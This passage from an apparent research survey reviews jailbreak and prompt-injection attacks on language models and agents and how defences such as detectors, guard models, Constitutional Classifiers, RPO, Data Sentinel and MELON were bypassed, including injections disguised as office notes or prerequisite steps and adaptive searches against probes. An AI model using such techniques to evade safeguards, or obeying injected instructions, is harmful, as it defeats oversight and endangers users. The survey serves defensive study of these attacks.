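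The best argument for such detectors is that they make the attacker satisfy several conditions with one short string of tokens. The 2026 experiments give some idea of how much work this adds. Derya and Sunar report an average of 39.6 steps per prompt for the attack on JBShield and 514.5 for the one on RTV, 13 times as many. The first figure apparently leaves out the 12 requests on which the search failed. If each of those used all 600 steps, the average over all 100 would be about 107, and the ratio about five.

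RTV looks better when measured by steps per successful attack. On the same assumption, the attacker needed about 230 steps for each success against JBShield and about 7,350 against RTV, 32 times as many. This comparison relies on the unconfirmed 7%. A faster search could also cancel the gain, and Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, claim one 33 times as fast as GCG.

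A defender could also add a perplexity filter. Hu and colleagues found that one did better than Gradient Cuff against their adaptive GCG, whose suffixes were still gibberish. The attack on JBShield doesn't optimise for fluency, so a filter might catch many of its suffixes too. An attacker would then have to add fluency as a third condition in the search, which should take more computation, but none of these experiments measured how much.

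## Hidden weights and outside classifiers as a defence, 2023 to 2026

The attacks on JBShield and RTV needed the defended model's activations and gradients. A company that offers its model only through a website or an API can keep these secret. It can also screen prompts and replies with classifiers that outsiders can't inspect, limit how many requests each account can send, and close accounts that keep sending harmful ones.

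### Attackers who lack the weights

Jain and colleagues focused mainly on grey-box attackers because anyone with the weights can fine-tune away a model's refusals, and many open models in 2023 had no safety training. They had in mind systems such as ChatGPT, where the attacker has no access to the language model's weights and perhaps none to the detection and moderation models around it.

However, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had broken detectors of adversarial images without having the detectors' weights. The usual method is a transfer attack, in which the attacker runs the search on a surrogate model whose weights they have, then tries the result on the real target.

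### Suffixes that worked on closed models in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested transfer when they introduced GCG. They optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. Each search used 25 requests. They then tried the suffixes on 388 test requests, with these success rates:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
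|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Joining the suffixes helped the attack on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer prompt and responded with a request for clarification. The PaLM 2 figures reflect an advantage for the attacker, who had eight tries at each request.

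GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers transferred better to closed models, on average, than those from their other surrogates. They suspected that a content filter had lowered their success rate in Claude's chat interface.

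A longer search on the surrogate models did not always help. During the four-model search, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, while success on the closed models rose in the first half and then declined, apparently because the suffix was starting to overfit to the surrogates.

### How reliably suffixes transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether the same procedure regularly produces suffixes that transfer. They ran three searches on each of three sets of surrogate models from Zou and colleagues, then tried the suffixes on 13 open models. Using Llama Guard to classify the answers, they measured how much the suffixes increased harmful answers to 25 AdvBench requests. Comparing against the same requests without a suffix avoids crediting the attack with requests that the model would have answered anyway.

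Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average rise in attack success rate was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained these three models on comparisons of better and worse answers, a method called preference training. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Meade and colleagues then ran searches on the preference-trained models themselves, using nine sets of surrogates, and again found no consistent transfer. Suffixes didn't carry over even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. But three suffixes optimised on the 13B model raised the rate of harmful answers on that same model by an average of 4 percentage points, and a suffix that hardly works on its own surrogate is a poor test of transfer. They stopped each search after at most 24 hours, and some searches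 had not converged.

They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find a transferable suffix, not that none exists. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because Zou and colleagues reported the better of two Vicuna suffixes and also counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked. An attacker can also try several suffixes, since only one has to work and failed searches use only computing time.

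Meade and colleagues also found that how often a model refuses plain harmful requests is a poor guide to how well it resists adversarial suffixes. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 base model to imitate Llama-2-Chat's answers. On five sets of unsafe requests, the copy gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time on average. But GCG began to succeed on the copy within the first few steps, and took much longer to succeed on Llama-2-Chat.

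### What makes a suffix transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the refusal direction, which RTV monitors. For each of four models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, then tried each of the 10,000 resulting suffixes on the other 99 requests.

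For each combination they measured how far the suffix moved the activations away from refusal:

$$\Delta_{\text{push}} = \langle a_{\text{request}},\,v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}},\,v\rangle$$

Here *v* is the refusal direction, each *a* is the model's activation vector at the end of the prompt, and the angle brackets mean a dot product. If the request alone scores 8 and the request with the suffix scores 3, the push is 5. The same push would lower a request that scored 4 to −1.

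Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that started with a lower score were easier to break. Movement in other directions also helped, but less, and how much varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so an attacker doesn't need to optimise on requests that resemble their target.

Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama. This puts attackers at a disadvantage if their only surrogates are easier to jailbreak than the target.

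Some suffixes also work on many more requests than others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 suffixes for Google's Gemma 2, each optimised for a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Cutting the flow of information from the suffix to the chat-template tokens made many of these jailbreaks fail.

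### Transfer to models of 2025 and 2026

Recent results depend heavily on the target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared several attacks on three closed models, counting success on a single attempt and over repeated attempts:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single | 98.3% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| GCG, repeated | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| I-GCG, single | 37.2% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
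| I-GCG, repeated | 74% | 8% | 2% |
| "Adaptive", single | 92.7% | 4.5% | 11.9% |
| "Adaptive", repeated | 100% | 9% | 44% |

I-GCG is a later version of GCG that targets different opening words in the model's reply and updates tokens faster. Transferred GCG suffixes still broke GPT-3.5 almost every time but hardly ever worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. GCG's failure doesn't mean the model resists jailbreaks in general, because the attack listed as "Adaptive" broke it on 44% of requests when allowed repeated attempts.

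Better searches have improved transfer to some targets. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) introduced breadth-oriented suffix search (BOSS), which splits a single 500-step search into ten searches of 30 steps, then uses the remaining 200 steps to continue the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each. When choosing among suffixes, it gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss, because a suffix that works only on easy requests can still have a good average.

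Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on 200. With GCG as the underlying search, BOSS raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 43.3% to 80.5% and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 44.8% to 56.7%. The rate on Gemma-7B rose only from 5.8% to 7.2%, although its weights are public. Unlike Meade and colleagues, they don't subtract requests that a model would have answered without a suffix, so transfer may account for only part of these rates. Apart from Gemini, the targets were old or small models.

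Attackers can also generate suffixes in bulk. Liao and Sun trained a language model on suffixes that GCG had found, so that it could write new ones without a search. Its successor, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), was trained on attacks against the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat, then used to sample 200 suffixes per request against a version with circuit breakers. It succeeded on none of 100 test requests and on 10 of AdvBench's 520. This attack was transferred between two versions of the same model, and it did much worse than the searches that Geisler and colleagues later ran directly on circuit breakers.

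The newest closed models have so far been hard to attack with prompt injections optimised on small surrogate models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GCG to write injections for the data that an AI agent reads during a task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the unauthorised action. Across 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the model it was optimised on, but its injections did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5.

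TAP, which needs only queries, reached 45.2% on Qwen3-4B and about 5% on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower score to unstable optimisation at reasonable compute budgets. The failure to transfer may therefore be due to the quality of the injections as well as the difference between the models.

Attacks that don't use gradients show the same lopsided transfer that Ball and colleagues found. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people wrote injections. Injections that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on all the other models, 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. Only 44 attacks had broken Opus, so that group contains only unusually strong attacks.

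Even closely related models don't always share weaknesses. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find attacks on four generations of Gemma. The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were found on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others. An earlier version of the paper gave higher transfer rates, such as 49% to 52% into Gemma 1, because it counted every reply that wasn't a refusal, and most of those replies were harmless.

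### Why limits on attempts matter

A low success rate protects little if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). The chance is 9.6% for ten attempts and 99.3% for 500. A provider can therefore make a successful attack much less likely by stopping an account after ten suspicious requests, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.

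Real attempts are not independent, since some requests fail every time and others succeed easily. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) took a language model trained to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Terra and tested it on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in that family. The attacking model succeeded 2.9% of the time with one attempt and 7.3% with ten, compared with the 25% expected if the ten attempts were independent.

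The larger danger is that an attacker can learn from the attempts. The attacking model's success rate against Terra was initially 6.1% in ten attempts, and further reinforcement learning against Terra raised it to 45.0%. The same training might work against Sol, but the researchers didn't have the budget for the queries. Limits on attempts restrict this learning as well as simple repetition.

It may also help to hide which attempts succeeded. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model an attacker who disguises requests by combining techniques such as role-play and metaphor. The defender has a budget *c*, and one unit is enough to block one request in one disguise. If blocking one disguise gives no protection against any other, the attacker's success rate is

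$$1-\frac{c}{m}\,p_{\max}$$

where *m* is the number of possible disguises and $p_{\max}$ is the share of attacks that seek the most common request. With 20 techniques used three at a time, there are 1,140 disguises. A budget of 10 then blocks less than 0.2% of attacks if the most common request makes up a fifth of them.

If the defender can mislead the attacker about which disguise works, perhaps by giving a harmless, uninformative answer instead of a refusal, the attacker keeps using a disguise that the defender already covers. The same budget is then enough to block the ten most common requests completely. Both results rest on extreme assumptions. Real classifiers can generalise from one disguise to another, and an attacker who knows the subject may notice the answers are useless.

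### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built a system of outside classifiers and paid people to try to break it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to most requests in a dangerous field, such as chemical or biological weapons. They reason that someone without expertise needs many correct answers to carry out a project in such a field, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful.

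The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that allow content such as high-school chemistry and forbid content such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, and another model generates new attacks. Two classifiers, both language models, are trained on the resulting data.

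The input classifier examines the prompt. At each token of the reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and cuts the reply off if that score passes a threshold. A GCG suffix that succeeds against the chat model can still fail, because the attacker also has to disguise the harmful answer or fool the output classifier.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine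 reports showed it answering more than six questions at that level.

This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The success rate of a set of automatically assembled jailbreaks fell from 86% to below 5%. But this evaluation was static, and nobody spent thousands of hours trying to break the second version. The strongest evidence for robustness and the evidence for practicality therefore come from different systems.

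Participants in the first test knew the system's architecture and learned which answers had passed the 50% mark, which is more help than a real attacker would get. The techniques they reported included role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, encodings, and help from other language models, but not gradient search. The most successful reports mostly involved rewording the questions to sound innocent or eliciting very long answers that collected points from the automatic grader, so some of the successes may have had little practical use.

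### A version that uses less computation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks.

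Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. To reduce the computation, they added a first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

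Training the probe is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges, and a harmful reply can begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the training loss at token *t* by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and τ is set to 1. If two positions have scores of 3 and −1, the first gets 98% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat a harmless beginning as harmless without much penalty. On ordinary exchanges, the same weighting heavily penalises any position where the probe is wrongly confident of harm.

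About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, where the final score combines the probe and a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with paid red-teamers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Computation, relative to earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
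|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and they took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability. The system clearly saves computation, but it is unclear whether it is more robust than the plain two-stage design. At that design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one is consistent with no improvement. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

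All 198,000 queries are fewer than the 256,000 evaluations in one standard GCG search. An attacker who can only send prompts would have to run such a search through accounts that the provider can watch and close. An attacker with the weights could run it in private, and the probe would be as exposed as JBShield. The results for Constitutional Classifiers therefore apply to the whole hosted system, including its secrecy, and don't show how well the classifiers would withstand a gradient attack.

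### Models with public weights

Secrecy cannot protect a model that anyone can download. An attacker can run it without the classifiers, make unlimited attempts without an account, and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Safety training may still slow down an attacker who only uses GCG, as it did in Meade and colleagues' tests of preference-trained models.

A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers is only partly protected. It can add secret classifiers and limit attempts, but an attacker can download the same model and prepare suffixes that work on it. The attacker then needs live queries only to get past the classifiers. If the company uses a public guard model, the attacker can prepare for that too, as was done with GCG against Kumar and colleagues' DistilBERT filter.

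## Twelve defences re-tested with adaptive attacks, October 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat each defence and broke most of them at least 90% of the time. They relied mostly on search methods that don't use gradients, which still work when hidden weights stop an attacker from computing them. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

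### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe every attack as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by running it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that generates them, and begin again.

GCG is one version of this loop, in which the gradient proposes candidates and the loss scores them. The loop needs only some feedback on how close a prompt came to succeeding, so it can also run without gradients. Nasr and colleagues used four versions, and they argue that a defence isn't robust if even one version of the loop defeats it.

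The gradient attacker, GCG, was run against only one defence, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which Zhou, Li and Wang introduced in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024).

The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training that writes prompts. In each session, it sends a prompt to the defended system, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 sessions per request, and training then adjusts its weights to favour the sessions that scored best. The attacker also receives the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defence. For RPO and circuit breakers, the score combines the model's probability of giving a target reply with the verdict of HarmBench's classifier, so the attacker uses the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

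The search attacker uses an evolutionary algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro generates eight new attempts at a time from earlier ones. Another language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the system's response, because a pass or fail result would not show whether the search was making progress. The algorithm groups attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group, so that the search doesn't settle on a single idea. The search ends after at most 800 queries.

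The last attackers were more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as e-mail and Slack to carry out a user's task. Contestants could watch the agent's actions as it processed their text, then revise and resubmit it. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so contestants had a reason to keep looking for shorter ones.

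### The results

This table compares the new success rates with those of earlier attacks. The AgentDojo rows give results for the search attack, and all except the Meta SecAlign row use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The earlier figures in those rows are for the benchmark's own fixed injection template.

| Defence | Type | Benchmark | Attackers | Earlier attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
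| Spotlighting | Prompt | AgentDojo | Search, people | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | AgentDojo | Search, people | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | HarmBench | Gradient, reinforcement learning | 3% to 30%, by model | 96% and 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 4% to 10%, by model | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Alpaca instructions | Reinforcement learning | — | 100% |
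| Meta SecAlign | Training | AgentDojo | Search, people | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Guard model | AgentDojo | Search, people | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Guard model | AgentDojo | Search, people | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Guard model | AgentDojo | Search, people | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Guard model | AgentDojo | Search, people | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | OpenPromptInjection | Reinforcement learning | Near 0% | Over 80% (task accuracy) |
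| MELON | Secret | AgentDojo | Search, people | 0% | 89% |

The fixed template succeeded on 30% of scenarios when Gemini 2.5 Pro had no defence, so Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success rate of even this old attack. PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely, and they would have looked secure in a static evaluation.

### RPO, a protective text found with gradients

RPO uses GCG's method for the opposite purpose. The developer searches for a string of 20 tokens that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the system adds this string after every user's message, where the user can't edit it. If *s* is the protective text, *r* a refusal, *y* a compliant opening and *A*(*x*) a harmful request *x* after a jailbreak *A*, the objective is

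$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{x}-\log p\big(r\mid A^{*}(x),\,s\big), \qquad A^{*}=\underset{A}{\arg\min}\;-\log p\big(y\mid A(x),\,s\big)$$

The second expression finds the jailbreak that works best against the current protective text, and the first adjusts the text to resist that jailbreak. This is the same nested problem as in adversarial training, but the defender changes a prompt instead of the model's weights.

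Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B with 25 harmful requests. Every 50 steps, they generated new GCG and PAIR attacks with the current protective text in place, compared them with a human-written jailbreak, and kept whichever had the lowest target-forcing loss on each request. The search changed the protective text token by token, as in GCG, and at each step kept whichever of 64 candidates made refusals most likely.

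The resulting text also protected other models. On JailbreakBench, it cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, and GCG prompts failed on all six models tested. Human-written jailbreaks still worked 70% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 79% without RPO, even though the search had included such jailbreaks. The results were weaker on HarmBench, where the average success rate of six attacks on GPT-4 fell from 19.2% to 15.7%, and PAIR's fell from 33.8% to 31.2%.

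RPO adds only 20 tokens to each prompt, but it made answers slightly worse. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench fell from 6.57 to 5.96, and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20. Models sometimes mentioned the protective text in their replies, mostly when the user's message was short. Because strong attacks tend to be long, Zhou and colleagues suggest applying RPO only to longer messages, but then it would not protect against short jailbreaks.

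The RPO paper also offers a theoretical guarantee for attacks that RPO hasn't trained against. As printed, the guarantee improves as the new attacker gets stronger, which contradicts the paper's own explanation. This happens because the formula scores the defended model under the old attacks and the undefended model under the new ones, so it doesn't bound what a stronger attacker can do to the defended model.

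Zhou and colleagues did test RPO against adaptive attacks. They optimised GCG suffixes for 500 steps with the protective text in place, and these succeeded on 1% of requests on Vicuna and none on Llama-2. An adaptive version of PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests on Vicuna and none on Llama-2. The Llama-2 result is weak evidence that RPO works, because the benchmark's GCG prompts succeeded on only 2% of requests when that model had no defence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks might break RPO.

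When Nasr and colleagues ran GCG against RPO on HarmBench, the attack succeeded 96% of the time. Their paper gives few details of the run, so it isn't clear how much of the increase from 1% came from more computation, different requests or a different model. Zhou and colleagues list lower GCG success rates on HarmBench even without a defence, at 65.6% for Vicuna-13B and 31.9% for Llama-2-7B. Much of the 96% may therefore be due to a better search in general rather than a weakness specific to RPO.

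Reinforcement learning did about as well, at 98%, with prompts that looked nothing like GCG suffixes. One asked for the forbidden material as a document in a spy thriller. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that beat models with prompting defences and the kinds that beat the same models without them. RPO's text was trained on GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks, but it was fixed after training, while the attacker could keep searching.

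### Reminders, guard models and secrets

The other two prompting defences try to keep an agent focused on the user's task. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Both are designed for injections that distract the model from what the user wants. Many successful injections instead presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Reminding the agent of the user's request doesn't help against this, because the attacker's task appears to be part of that request.

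Three of the four guard models are small classifiers from the BERT family, fine-tuned on known attacks and harmless text, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The search attacker had access to each guard's verdict and confidence score, which showed when a rewording had made an injection look more innocent. The successful injections often resembled ordinary office notes, such as a reminder to follow a company procedure. A classifier can't flag notes like these without also flagging a lot of harmless text, unless it is given the user's request. Nasr and colleagues still recommend guard models as one part of a larger defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

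The remaining two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a separate model, the detector, a secret key and the untrusted text, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably overridden its instructions. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker to write a prefix that switches the target model's task from judging sentiment to detecting spam, or the reverse, without triggering the detector. The target model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The prefix redefined the task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so the detector could still repeat the key.

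MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the data. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, such as sending the same e-mail, they must have come from the data. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Once the attacker knew how MELON works, it wrote injections that told the agent to behave differently when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

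### How much the defences added

The same search was also run on three other models, with and without each defence. One of them, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections, so adding another defence to it tests two defences together. The table gives success rates, with the median number of queries before the first success in brackets. The medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

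| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (13) | 75% (58) | 100% (14) | 96% (37) |
| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 47% (73.5) | 99% (14) | 99% (37) |
| PIGuard | 71% (46) | 49% (82) | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |
| MELON | 89% (20) | 71% (110) | 95% (13) | 84% (77) |

GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted attacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard. The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defence. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, an exception to the paper's statement that prompting defences offer no improvement. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

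Combining Meta SecAlign with PIGuard did not lower the attack success rate below that of PIGuard on ordinary Llama, but it raised the median number of queries needed to find a successful attack from 45 to 93.

PIGuard's resistance came with a large drop in usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard. A developer would probably have to loosen a guard model this strict before using it, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain robust afterwards.

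### People did better than the search

On the 29 scenarios that allow a comparison, the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries, while at least one contestant succeeded on every scenario. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search had a single run with no restarts. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person was therefore roughly as good as the search, and the contestants' perfect score came from pooling many people's ideas.

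The competition also recorded the share of individual attempts that succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, this share was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, and 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. These defences probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants resubmitted shorter versions of successful injections to earn more points, so the share depends heavily on how they played. MELON produced the clearest reduction, from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on.

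### What this means for gradient attacks

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. They used GCG against only one defence, where it worked 96% of the time, so their experiments don't test this judgement. The other eleven defences also failed, but those results don't show that a gradient attack would beat them.

The results confirm that resistance to GCG is weak evidence of resistance to attacks in general. Unmodified GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, while a reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on all of them. Data Sentinel's developers had tested it against GCG and reported that it missed almost no attacks, but a reinforcement-learning attack also got past it.

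Gradient attacks can still work well if researchers adapt them to the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had broken eight defences this way about half a year earlier, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, with full access to the agents, the defences and their prompts. Across 100 test cases, every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time.

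Three of the eight defences were detectors, four altered or added to the prompt, and one fine-tuned the model. For defences that only changed the prompt's layout or the model's weights, Zhan and colleagues ran GCG with the defence in place, using the start of the attacker's tool call as the target output. For two of the detectors, they added the detector's classification to the loss. One of these was Protect AI's detector, which Nasr and colleagues also defeated, using an LLM-guided search. It tokenises text differently from the agent, so Zhan and colleagues' gradient search alternated between one step against the agent and one against the detector. The detector had flagged 61 of the 100 original injections. After the attack, it flagged 1 of those aimed at Vicuna and 10 of those aimed at Llama-3.

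The other two attacks put earlier ideas into practice. To beat a perplexity filter, Zhan and colleagues used Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, which writes readable text. To beat paraphrasing, they used the two-stage search that Jain and colleagues had demonstrated on a single prompt. The table shows how much the adaptation mattered:

| Defence | Agent | Ordinary GCG | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
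| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

A researcher who ran only ordinary GCG would have concluded that paraphrasing protects the Llama-3 agent.

Zhan and colleagues note that their attacks succeeded more often than the original injections did on undefended agents, where the success rates were 56% for Vicuna and 9% for Llama-3. But the original injections contained no optimised string, so this comparison can't show that the defences were useless. The attack also controls only the agent's first action. In test cases that required the agent to find private data and then send it to the attacker, the attacks raised the average success rate of the sending step on Vicuna only from 64% to 75%.

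Both agents were small, and the attacker had complete access to them. Gradients are most useful in that setting, but Hofer and colleagues' GCG injections still mostly failed. An attacker can't compute gradients for a large closed model, but can use reinforcement learning if the service reveals probabilities, or an LLM-guided search if it returns only text.

### Whether a bigger attack budget counts as security

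Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Two years earlier, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues had argued that making attacks harder is part of a defence's value. Image researchers limit how much an attacker may change a picture, to keep the change hard to see. That limit makes little sense for text, because nobody checks prompts for hidden changes and a prompt can be very long. Jain and colleagues would therefore limit the number of model evaluations instead. They add that nobody could simulate attacks for research without some such limit.

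They also point to commercial systems that get much of their security from secrecy, such as Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID. For future research, they ask whether anyone could prove that breaking a given defence requires at least a certain amount of computation.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a system can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with many real systems that current technology can't break. But they argue that a defence must withstand far more than a day of computation on a GPU cluster to count as secure.

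Even by Jain and colleagues' standard, most of these defences did poorly. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting raised the median number of queries per success from 13 to 14, MELON raised it to 20, and PIGuard raised it to 46. On Llama-3.3-70B, Meta SecAlign and PIGuard together raised it from 14 to 93, less than a sevenfold increase. The medians leave out failed searches, so the true increases are somewhat larger, but an attacker could still make that many queries.

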